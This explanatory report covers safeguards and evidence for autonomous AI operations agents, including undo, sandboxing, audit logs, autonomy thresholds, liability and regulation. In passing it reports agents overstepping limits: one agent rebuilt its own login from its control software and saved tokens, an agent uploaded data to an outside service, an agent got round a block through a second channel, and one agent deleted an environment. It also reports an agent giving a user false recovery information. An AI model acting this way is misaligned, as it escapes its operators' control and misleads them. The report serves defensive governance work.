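| Second attempt: cut connections to 13 per replica | 10 | 130 | Slow payments | 5 |
| Second attempt: scale to 15 | 15 | 195 | Normal service | 0 |

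The first attempt clears the original alerts but sets off three new ones and breaks two agreements, on successful payments and checkouts. Severity rises to 9, so Stratus reverses the change. Having seen the refused connections, the agent reduces each replica's share of connections before it scales again. If 13 connections are enough for each replica, the second attempt succeeds.

If the second attempt had also failed, Stratus would have first returned to ten replicas and then restored 20 connections for each. The order matters because, if the connections were restored first, 15 replicas would briefly try to open 300 connections.

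The undo restores the number of replicas but not the failed payments. The service receives about 230 requests a minute, so if a third of them fail for three minutes, that is about 230 failed payments. The guarantee still holds, because severity is 5 before and after the attempt. Stratus allows nine retries, and ten attempts as bad as this one would use almost a quarter of the month's error budget.

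A canary would have exposed the same problem with fewer failed payments. If the agent had added one replica instead of five, about 60 payments would have failed in three minutes.

### Where the assumptions break

Stratus's one-writer rule covers only its own agents, so engineers, autoscalers and release pipelines can change the system at the same time. If an engineer raises the database's limit and sets the service to 20 replicas during the first attempt, Stratus may then undo its own change by returning the service to ten, which also removes the engineer's repair. AWS's slow Enactor did similar damage when it replaced a new plan with an old one.

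To avoid this, the undo agent should check that each setting is still as Stratus left it and call an engineer if it isn't. Outside changes can also distort the severity comparison. If traffic happens to fall during an attempt, severity may drop and Stratus may keep a harmful change.

Some actions can't be faithfully undone, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge for application data and interactions with outside systems. Sah and colleagues classify effects as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. An agent can reset a replica count, and it can compensate for a duplicate charge with a refund, though the customer will have been without the money in the meantime. It can't unsend a message or recover deleted data that has no backup.

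*SagaLLM* (2025) proposes splitting a long task into steps that the system commits separately, each with a compensating step to run if a later one fails. Someone has to define these compensating steps in advance. The agent also needs to find out whether the original change went through. Sah and colleagues tested a recovery tool that kept a journal of its own calls but could not query the remote system, and it performed hardly better than plain retries.

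Limiting the number of commands doesn't limit harm very well, because one command can shut down every replica. A limit on transaction length or on failed requests would be more useful.

Harm can also appear after Stratus has decided to keep a change. If the agent raises the memory limit of a leaking service, severity falls at once but the service crashes hours later. Lost data may never trigger an alert, so Stratus might count an empty replacement disk, like those two Railway customers reported, as a successful repair.

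A team can keep the recorded state and repeat the checks after an hour and again after a day. But by then other changes may depend on the one the team wants to reverse, so a late undo is riskier. Zhao and colleagues describe the guarantee as conditional and note that nobody has measured it in production.

### Restricting the environment instead of the agent

Stratus also checks each command against a list of rules, though Chen and colleagues concede that the rules may miss some destructive actions. In an article for Microsoft, Mehta argues that a team should assume the agent will eventually do something wrong and put the limits where the agent can't reach them.

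Two of the company's own incidents, neither involving an attacker, led to this view. In an early test, the agent's temporary access token for GitHub, a site that stores source code, expired. The agent read the source code of its own control software, reconstructed the login procedure and prompted a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens for later use. In the other incident, the agent had to read a screenshot but had no tool for images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. This was a test image, but the agent could have sent customer data the same way.

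Microsoft responded by moving the code that the agent writes and runs into a small virtual machine, separate from the control software. The agent can install programs and change files there, but it can't read or alter the software that controls it. The network blocks every outside destination that the team hasn't allowed, so another attempt to upload a screenshot would fail whichever command the agent used. This is the main advantage over rules about commands, since an agent can often achieve the same effect with several different tools.

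The approach doesn't replace the other safeguards. If the agent has permission to restart a service, its environment can't check whether a particular restart is a good idea. Microsoft also keeps narrow permissions and human approval, despite the article's title, "Stop restricting the agent".

The barriers can have gaps. Microsoft recently found that its agent could still perform a blocked action through a second channel. It also found that an outside tool server could expand what it offered after a team had connected it, without anyone noticing. The article doesn't report how many incidents happened before and after the redesign, so the redesign's effect is hard to judge.

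Customers also have to choose the right settings. As of June 2026, Microsoft's *network integration* documentation listed unrestricted network access as the default but recommended it only for short-term development or testing without sensitive data. A customer who kept the default would apparently have had no network restrictions to block the screenshot upload.

### What an audit log has to record

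After a failed action, engineers need to reconstruct what the agent did and why. Microsoft wants a platform to identify, for each important action, who asked for it, what it did and affected, what data it carried, what evidence supported it and whose authority it used. Zhao and colleagues also want a record of the alternatives the agent considered, the policy checks and the verified outcome. The table applies these requirements to the failed scaling attempt.

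| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger and authority | Alert for slow payments; response plan allows up to five extra replicas |
| Evidence, with source and time | CPU at 90% at 2:10 a.m.; no query about database connections |
| Alternatives considered | Roll back the latest release |
| Exact command and policy result | Set payment service to 15 replicas; allowed |
| Response from the platform | Change committed at 2:11 |
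| Effect on customers | A third of requests failing at 2:13 |
| Follow-up | Undo to ten replicas at 2:14; response times still too slow |

The evidence entry is the most useful one here, because it shows the agent never checked the database before scaling. A log of commands alone would show that the change failed but not which check could have prevented it. The log should also record the versions of the model, its instructions and its tools, since any of them may have changed by the time someone investigates.

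Cloud platforms may not record all this by default. According to Microsoft, customers who connect its agent to Google Cloud may need to turn on extra logging to record what the agent reads. Microsoft also recommends routing outbound network traffic through the customer's own virtual network to get a full record of it.

The agent should not be able to edit the log, and its own explanation is not a substitute for it. Replit's agent, for example, gave its user false information about whether he could recover his data. In the Cost Explorer case, a public record of approvals would show whether Kiro asked for approval before it acted.

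A detailed log can create a security risk. During one investigation, Microsoft's agent found a password or similar credential in a customer's source code. It copied the credential into its report and its memory, along with a reminder not to use it. Anyone who could read the report could then see the credential. The log should record where the agent found a secret, but not the secret itself.

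## When is there enough evidence to let an agent act without approval?

To judge whether an agent is right often enough to act without approval, a team needs a record of the agent's decisions and their results. Narrow permissions, a working undo and a complete log limit the damage the agent can do, but they don't show that it is right often enough. The necessary length of the record depends on how the team collected it and how much harm one error could do.

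### Five grades of evidence

Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence behind a system from E0 to E4. The table applies their grades to an agent that rolls back faulty releases.

| Grade | Evidence | What it can justify | What it cannot justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0, concept | An untested design | Building a prototype | Any claim about performance |
| E1, benchmark | Tests on public or constructed data, including injected faults | Choosing one agent over another for further tests | Expecting the same results on failures that arise by themselves |
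| E2, production replay | Offline tests on a company's past incidents | Claiming that the agent can diagnose incidents like these | Claiming that its rollbacks would have worked |
| E3, deployment or user study | Use by engineers, or a trial on live incidents without changes | Claiming that engineers can and do use the agent | Claiming that services recover sooner |
| E4, controlled outcome | A live comparison that measures recovery and harm | Letting the agent perform the tested action in similar conditions | Letting it perform other actions |

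A grade covers only the part of the system that its makers tested. If a company runs an agent's data collector in production but tests the agent's diagnoses on old incidents, the diagnoses have only E2 evidence. A high grade doesn't imply a good result, since an agent can do badly in a controlled comparison.

*Investigating Memory Failure Prediction Across CPU Architectures* (2024) shows how acting on even good predictions can cause more interruptions than it prevents. When a cloud provider expects a machine to fail, it moves the customers' virtual machines elsewhere, and some of these moves interrupt the customer. Suppose the provider empties 100 machines, each running one virtual machine, and 20 of them would have failed. If 30% of the moves cause an interruption, the provider causes 30 interruptions to prevent 20. Acting on the predictions reduces interruptions only if the share of correct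 predictions is higher than the share of disruptive moves.

### Why evidence thins as authority rises

Of the two audited systems that could make changes, Nissist reaches E3 and Stratus only E1. Zhao and colleagues explain that executing an action exposes production to the error the evaluation is meant to measure.

A team can test a read-only agent safely by comparing its diagnosis with the engineer's. But the team has to let a wrong rollback happen to measure the damage it causes. A controlled comparison also needs incidents in which the agent doesn't act, even though it might have fixed some of them sooner.

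Production use alone doesn't provide enough evidence. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair network equipment at a major cloud provider. Malik, who works on Microsoft Azure's network, reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood failures without human help and act needlessly in under 5% of cases, with no visible harm to customers. But the paper gives no case counts, and no harm in 100 needless actions would be much weaker evidence than no harm in 100,000. The paper also reports that the agents' repairs took minutes while human-led repairs took hours, but the agents may have handled easier incidents.

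### Narya's production experiments

The only E4 result in the survey comes from Narya, a system Microsoft put into production in June 2019, before today's language-model agents. Narya predicts failures of Azure's physical machines and tries to protect the virtual machines running on them (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020, *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions*).

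Narya could choose only from a short list of actions:

- do nothing;
- avoid or block new virtual machines on the suspect machine;
- move running virtual machines elsewhere with little disruption, known as live migration;
- disconnect virtual machines and move them, with some interruption;
- restart the host's operating system while preserving the virtual machines;
- shut the machine down and send it for diagnosis.

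Narya chose from a few fixed plans that engineers had put together. Before Narya, Azure followed the same plan for every predicted failure. It blocked new virtual machines from the server, tried to live-migrate the existing ones, waited seven days, forced off any that remained and sent the server for repair. If the server was healthy, this interrupted customers unnecessarily, and about a fifth of Narya's predictions were wrong.

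To find a better plan, Narya divided suspect machines among the alternatives, using a hash that worked like a random draw. Each machine kept its plan throughout an experiment, because repeated faults on one machine are related. Narya counted interruptions for 10 to 30 days, including those on the machines that received the moved customers. Once one plan was clearly better, Narya used it for all suspect machines. In some experiments, it instead gave more machines to the plan that was doing best so far, while still trying the others.

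Across nine experiments in March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions by an estimated 26.2% compared with the old plan. Always choosing the best of the tested plans would have reduced them by 35.4%. Both figures cover only the hardware-related failures that Narya targeted. The fifteen-month period that the survey gives for this comparison is actually how long Narya had been running. The published monthly reductions for January to August 2020 are mostly between 20% and 40%.

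Offline tests can miss reasons an action will fail. After a few promising offline results, engineers had Narya try restarting the host system on machines with disk controller errors. The restart failed on all 51 machines because they did not meet the preconditions for it.

*Deoxys* (2024), a later system for choosing such actions, learns offline instead, because experiments in production can make performance worse. Some customers do get the inferior plan until the result is clear. Narya's completed experiments took between 12 and 140 days, and two never produced a clear winner. But without them, the engineers might have kept using a restart that never worked.

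Narya could produce E4 evidence because it had few actions, an outcome that software could count, and hundreds to thousands of requests a day. An operations agent that composes a new repair for an unfamiliar incident has far fewer comparable cases. Even with Narya, people had to analyse the experiments and watch support tickets, because its count of interruptions missed some harm to customers.

Microsoft has kept the range of actions narrow in Narya's successor, which began operating in 2024. In *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues describe a system that blocks new work on a suspect machine, moves customers off it and sends it for repair. Microsoft says the system has cut reboots by a further 36% or more.

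### A path from replay to autonomy

The path below, for an agent that restarts payment replicas, largely follows the one Zhao and colleagues recommend. They advise starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Restarting one of ten replicas comes close, though it can't be undone.

| Step | What the agent does | What to record | What returns it to the step before |
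|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Works through past incidents | Diagnosis, evidence, proposed action, time, cost and cases it declined | It has no earlier step, so the team fixes the agent and repeats the replay |
| Shadow running | Investigates live incidents but changes nothing | Its proposal beside the engineer's action, and when each was ready | Unsupported conclusions, or a change in the available telemetry |
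| Proposals with approval | Restarts a replica after an engineer agrees | All proposals, including rejected and edited ones; review time; state of the service an hour and a day later | Too many wrong proposals, or more failed restarts |
| One action on one service | Restarts one payment replica without asking | Recovery time, failed requests, recurrences and human interventions | A severe error, too many failed restarts, a spent error budget, or a new model or tool |
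| Widening | Gains one further action or service | A separate record for each addition | The same events, applied to that addition |

In a replay, the agent should see only the data that was available at each moment, because a completed incident report contains the answer. Shadow running avoids this problem but can't show the result of an action that nobody took. If the agent would have restarted a replica and the engineer rolled back the release, nobody learns whether the restart would have worked. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated trading, which can test a strategy but not how a real market will react to it.

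A team can observe the results of restarts that engineers approve, but those results overstate the agent's reliability because engineers reject some of its bad proposals. Suppose 80 approved restarts all succeed and engineers correctly reject four others. The agent was wrong in four of 84 proposals, or 4.8%, and all four would have run without review.

Approval rates can also be misleading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a proposal to give an agent more autonomy when people approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, but no measurement supports that threshold. It also warns against doing so when approvals and rollbacks rise together, because reviewers could have stopped checking. Bilal and colleagues found no study focused on how people perform when they work with an operational language-model agent over long periods, so a team has to test its own reviewers.

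When the agent first acts alone, the team can copy Narya's method by letting it restart a replica immediately in a random half of eligible incidents and requiring approval in the other half. Comparing recovery times and failed requests between the two halves would give the team E4 evidence for that restart on that service.

The agent should need approval again once the service has used up its error budget, even if other faults used it up, because the service has no margin left for another wrong action. A team with good evidence that unattended restarts shorten outages could agree on an exception in advance.

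Demoting an agent can be much quicker than promoting it. The system that Malik describes automatically lowers an agent's authority for one type of incident when too many repairs of that type fail. If failures rise across all types, every agent can go back to only giving advice. A waiting period before the next promotion keeps an agent from switching back and forth between levels of authority.

Expanding an agent's authority requires new evidence, even when the change looks small. Under the policy in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, an agent needs a new promotion to gain permission for even one consequential request it couldn't make before. For example, raising its limit from one replica to three would require a new promotion. Zhao and colleagues expect higher authority to consist of many narrow permissions of this kind rather than one agent with general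 control.

### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose an agent is wrong in a fraction $p$ of cases and the cases are independent. The chance that it completes $n$ cases without an error is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on its error rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, uses it to warn against calling a technique safe just because nothing has gone wrong yet.

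The target is the earlier break-even rate, which is 33% if an error wastes one hour and 3.7% if it wastes 13 hours. The table gives the approximate number of cases needed for each target and includes a third target of 0.1% for errors that a team can almost never accept.

| Errors in the trial | To show a rate below 33% | Below 3.7% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 80 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 13 | 128 | 4,700 |
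| 2 | 17 | 170 | 6,300 |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) criticises the common rule of letting an agent act alone after ten clean approvals, because its true failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. If an error wastes one hour, ten cases are enough to show that the agent breaks even, but they are far too few if an error wastes 13 hours. Taneja and Weber's company, Pheo, develops software that controls agents' actions.

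Microsoft suggests two to four weeks of observation, which would yield 20 to 40 cases at ten proposals a week. Even if all were correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be 14% with 20 cases and 7% with 40. Reaching 80 cases would take eight weeks.

A strict test also rejects many good agents. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time has a 45% chance of completing 80 cases without an error. Allowing one error in 128 cases raises its chance of passing to 63%. The team has to choose one of these tests before the trial starts. If it plans for 80 clean cases and extends the trial to 128 after an error, an agent with a true error rate of 3.7% has about a 7% chance of passing instead of 5%.

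An agent that passes the test can still make errors. If it is wrong 3.7% of the time, it has a 95% chance of making at least one error in its next 80 actions.

### Why 80 cases may be worth much less

The calculation assumes that incidents are independent, but they often share a cause. Suppose the 80 restarts came from eight underlying faults, and all restarts for a given fault succeed or fail together. The team then has eight independent cases, and the upper bound rises from 3.7% to 31%. Recording the underlying fault for each incident would show how many independent cases the team has.

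Future cases may also differ from those in the agent's record. Eighty restarts on quiet nights are weak evidence of how a restart would go at the peak of a sale, when the other nine replicas have no spare capacity. The team could require some cases at high load, or let the agent act without approval only in conditions its record covers.

Rare, severe errors are the hardest to detect by counting. An agent that destroys data once in 1,000 actions has a 92% chance of completing 80 actions without destroying any. At ten clean cases a week, showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would take nearly six years. For some actions, therefore, even a clean record within a team can't provide enough evidence to remove approval. In the system that Taneja and Weber describe, 13 of 33 classes of action always stay under review because they are too severe.

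The record also loses value as the system changes. In one Narya experiment, doing nothing about a disk timeout seemed the better choice from January 2020, but in late March moving the virtual machines became better. Levy and colleagues never established why. Narya therefore gives older results less weight when it shifts machines towards the best plan, and after three months they count for almost nothing. If a team discarded its results after three months, a service with two restarts a week would never have more than about 26 current cases, so it could not reach 80.

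A change to an agent's model, tools or instructions can change its behaviour. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, automatically lowers an agent's authority if a new model does worse on replayed tests. An operations team could replay its 80 incidents in the same way after any of these changes. The old results are still useful where the updated agent chooses the same restart under the same conditions, but if it chooses something else, the team has no result for that choice and needs to return the agent to shadow running or approval.

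## Who answers for the agent's actions, and which rules apply?

When an agent restarts a system without approval and the restart goes wrong, no engineer has agreed to it, but someone still has to explain it to customers, managers and perhaps a regulator. Several parties made the restart possible, and each controlled a different part of it. The table shows how a company might divide responsibility for the payment incident.

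| Party | What it controlled | When the failure is mainly its own |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who started the agent or approved the action | Whether to use the agent on this incident | The proposal showed the mistake, and the engineer had time to read it |
| The owner of the payment service | What the agent may do unattended | The policy allowed all ten replicas to restart at once |
| Whoever granted the role | What the agent's account can reach | The account could also delete the database |
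| The vendor | How the agent behaves and which settings it starts with | The agent got past a limit that the customer had set correctly |

The engineer who approved the restart is the easiest to blame because the log contains their name and the time. But punishing them would not change the policy or the approval request, which listed only evidence in favor of restarting.

It makes more sense for the service owner to answer for the outcome and the others for their own part, since the owner can change the policy. The company has to assign these responsibilities before an incident. The person who granted the role may work on another team and not know that the payment team has since switched its response plan to Autonomous.

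### "User error" or "AI autonomy"

Amazon blamed the Cost Explorer outage on user error, while the newspaper's sources stressed that Kiro itself chose to delete the environment. If a badly configured role caused the outage, Amazon should narrow the role and add a second reviewer, but it can keep the agent. If the cause was the agent's choice, Amazon also needs to find out how often the agent chooses destructive fixes, and perhaps replace it.

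Whether the team classifies a failure as user error also affects the agent's record. Suppose an agent completes 80 restarts correctly, then takes down a service with the 81st. If the team calls this user error and excludes it, the upper bound on the agent's error rate stays at 3.7%. If the team counts it, the bound rises to 5.7%, which is too high for an agent whose errors take up 13 hours each.

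An overly broad role causes harm only when a person or system makes a bad decision with it, so the same outage can involve both failures. A review should record the permission and the decision separately.

The distinction matters much less for AWS's customers. AWS also sells Kiro, and if the tool deleted a customer's environment, AWS's standard terms would leave the customer with most of the loss under either interpretation.

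### Who bears the loss under the vendors' terms

In its Responsible AI Policy, AWS (2025) makes customers and their users responsible for all decisions, advice, actions and failures to act that are based on their use of its AI services. The customer is therefore also responsible if an agent does nothing while a service fails. The policy requires human oversight for "consequential decisions", such as medical diagnoses, hiring and lending. Restarting a system is not obviously one of these, so the customer has to decide how much oversight a restart needs.

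AWS's general Customer Agreement (AWS, 2026) goes further, holding the customer responsible for all activity under its account, whether or not the customer authorised it, except where AWS's breach of the agreement caused the problem. That exception might help a customer whose agent made a change that the operator had refused. It would probably not help after a wrong diagnosis, because AWS provides its services "as is" and does not promise that they are error-free. Customers must also back up their own data.

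The AWS agreement excludes claims for lost revenue or unavailability, apart from any service credits. It caps most other damages at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the service that caused them. If a shop pays $2,000 a month for an agent, and a wrong restart stops sales worth $50,000 an hour for 13 hours, the shop loses $650,000. AWS owes nothing for the lost sales, and if the agent counts as the service at fault, it owes at most $24,000 for other damage. The cap does not apply where the law forbids it, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

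The AWS Service Terms (2026) list the operations agent, under its earlier name, and Kiro as AI services. AWS does not intend these services for critical systems whose failure could cause serious injury, death, or environmental or property damage. A customer who uses them in such systems bears the liability.

ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that in August AWS added the agent to its list of indemnified services. The indemnity covers claims that an agent's output infringes someone's intellectual property. It could help a customer if the agent copied protected code into a repair, but not if the repair stopped payments from going through.

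Features in preview come with even less protection. AWS offers no service-level agreement for them and warns that they may contain harmful defects. It also treats customers' observations about how these features perform as confidential, which may partly explain why there is so little independent evidence about new agents.

Microsoft's guidance is similar, though less explicit about money. Microsoft says in its documentation that Azure SRE Agent can "take actions on your behalf", which suggests that the customer has delegated the work but remains responsible for it. When customers build agents with Foundry, its development platform, Microsoft makes them responsible for complying with the law and urges caution where actions are irreversible, giving finance as an example. It also asks customers to test a related product, which investigates problems, on their own data and to train engineers on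 when to rely on human judgement.

This advice concerns safe use and does not determine who bears any losses, but a customer who ignored it would find it harder to blame Microsoft. The contract can also change. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) records that in November the company clarified its terms on the responsible use of AI output.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act places its most detailed duties, including logging and human oversight, on systems it classifies as high-risk. Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. The reason, according to Recital 55, is that a failure could endanger people on a large scale and disrupt social and economic life.

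A long payment outage disrupts economic life, but that does not by itself make an operations agent a safety component. The recital defines safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include only systems that directly protect the infrastructure against risks of physical harm or damage, and exclude those that merely inform, organise or optimise. The user must also be an organisation that an EU member state has identified as a critical entity.

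The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI system that controls the fire alarm in a cloud data centre as an example of a high-risk system. Systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load are not high-risk, because they improve service quality and operations. An agent that restarts or scales a payment service belongs in this second group.

A bank's payment service also fails a more basic test, because banking isn't on the Commission's list of digital infrastructure, which covers cloud services, data centres, telecommunications and the internet's naming systems. A cloud provider's DNS service is on the list, but an agent that managed DNS records would probably still not count as high-risk, because a missing record does no direct physical damage. On this reading, an agent could cause an outage as large as AWS's in October 2025 without being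 a high-risk system.

The Commission assesses whether a system's intended purpose is on the high-risk list, regardless of the agent's level of authority or any human involvement. A fire-alarm system can therefore be high-risk even if it needs a person's confirmation, while an agent that restarts web services without human approval is not. Dividing the work among several agents does not avoid the rules, because the Commission assesses linked agents together if their combined purpose is high-risk.

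The boundary is less clear for electricity. The Commission counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns. It excludes a system that warns the control centre of a coming outage, partly because that system does not act by itself and a false warning does not cause an outage. This reasoning would not apply to an agent that could switch loads.

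A power company should therefore check what the software being restarted controls, because restarting its billing website is very different from restarting a program that can shut down part of the grid. If the company uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose that the vendor never intended, Article 25 of the Act can transfer the vendor's legal duties as provider to the company.

None of these duties applies yet. National Law Review reports that they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, adds that systems in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make such systems comply. Operations agents often receive new models and tools, so their exemption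 could depend on which updates count as significant. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Rules for financial firms and other essential services

Financial firms in the EU already have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), whether or not they use AI. The act has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment companies and others.

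Under Article 9 of DORA, a financial firm has to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to its systems in a controlled way. The detailed rules require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request and implement it. A rollback is a change because it replaces the running software. A restart leaves the software and its settings as they were, so a firm could argue that it is routine operation. The firm should decide in advance whether to treat restarts as changes, and record that decision. Firms can handle emergency changes faster, but they have to document and reassess them afterwards.

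Under DORA, a firm also remains fully responsible for its compliance when it buys technology from an outside provider. The firm must keep a register of these contracts. Each contract must require the provider to help with incidents involving its service, at no extra cost or at a price agreed beforehand. Contracts for critical functions must also give the firm the right to inspect and audit the provider. A bank should check for these clauses before it connects an agent to its payment service, because a vendor's general terms may not contain them.

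In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the critical providers they oversee directly. This oversight gives supervisors information about these vendors, but it does not relieve banks of their own responsibility.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers many other essential services, including cloud providers, energy companies and hospitals. They must manage risks from their suppliers and report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. For banks, DORA's reporting rules take precedence. If a cloud provider's own agent caused a major outage, the provider would report under NIS2 and the affected banks under DORA.

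### One agent in three roles

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the management of public companies to assess every year their controls over financial reporting. Auditors therefore examine who can change the systems that produce the accounts. One common control, separation of duties, prevents the same person from both making and approving a change, because someone who could do both could alter the figures and hide the alteration.

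When one agent proposes, approves and executes a change, adding a second agent as reviewer does little to separate those roles if the same people write both agents' instructions. The two agents may also miss the same errors if they run on the same model.

This matters only for systems that affect the accounts. Restarting a shop's frontend rarely affects them, but rolling back a release that corrected an interest calculation could restore the old formula and produce thousands of wrong entries, even though the service looks healthy.

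For such systems, a company can require a person to approve each change to the software. For routine actions such as restarts, one team could approve a narrow policy in advance while another controls the agent's permissions. The log then has to show that each restart stayed within the policy.

Azure's Administrator role combines these duties. Some approvals in Autonomous mode are automatic, so an auditor should check whether a person gave each approval.

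### Voluntary frameworks

Official frameworks offer more specific advice on agents than most of these laws, but they are voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, define the points at which a person must approve an action, test the agent, and train the people who use it. An operations team could start by listing every write tool its agent has and naming a person who answers for each.

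In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents and published a concept paper on their identity and authorisation. In the paper, NIST asks how organisations should identify agents, limit their access and trace their actions to a responsible person. The paper sets no requirements, but a team can already act on these questions by giving each agent its own account and recording whose authority it used.

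ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI overall. It calls for assigned roles, risk assessments, event logs and a clear division of responsibility with suppliers. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard. A certificate shows that the organisation has a process for managing its agents, but not that the agents diagnose faults correctly.

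### A bank's outage at night

Suppose an EU bank lets an agent restart its payment service without approval. At 2:10 a.m. on a Tuesday, the agent responds to slow payments by restarting all ten replicas at once. With their caches empty, the replicas overload the database, and by 2:12 every payment fails. An engineer gets the alert at 2:15 and restores the service at 5:00, ending a full outage of 2 hours and 48 minutes.

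The bank first has to decide whether this is a major incident under DORA. A major incident must affect a critical service, which a payment service normally is, and must usually cross at least two thresholds. One is more than two hours of downtime for a service that supports a critical function. Another is affecting more than 10% of the service's clients, and here none of them could pay. The incident is therefore major, even though few people shop at that hour.

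The first report is due within four hours of this classification, and no later than 24 hours after the bank became aware of the incident. The table assumes the bank classifies the incident at 6:30 a.m. DORA does not assign the tasks to particular employees, so the first column shows one sensible arrangement.

| Who | What they have to do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Suspend the agent's write access and preserve its log | At once |
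| Service owner | Record the incident and assess its effects | Early enough for the classification at 6:30 |
| Compliance team | Send the first notification to the financial supervisor | 10:30 a.m. on Tuesday |
| Service owner and compliance team | Send an intermediate report | Within 72 hours of the first notification |
| Customer service | Tell clients if the outage affects their financial interests | Without undue delay |
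| Vendor | Help the bank investigate | As the contract requires |
| Service owner and compliance team | Send a final report with the root cause | Within a month of the latest intermediate report |

It is unclear when the bank became aware. The agent received an alert about slow payments before 2:10, but no person knew of the outage until 2:15. A few minutes hardly matter here, but if an agent worked on a failing service for three hours before it called anyone, the bank could lose three of its 24 hours. A cautious bank would count from the first alert that showed the failure.

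Senior managers also need to hear about the incident, because DORA makes the bank's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk. The final report has to explain why the bank's policy let the agent restart ten replicas together and why nothing checked the database first. Blaming the agent's diagnosis is not enough. The bank owes the supervisor this explanation even though it may recover little or nothing from the vendor.

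A shorter outage could still become part of a major incident. Suppose the service had recovered after 40 minutes, without crossing enough thresholds to count as major, and the agent made the same mistake again four months later. DORA's detailed rules treat incidents that recur within six months with the same apparent root cause as one major incident if together they meet the criteria. The bank therefore has to record small failures too, including those that a restart seemed to fix.
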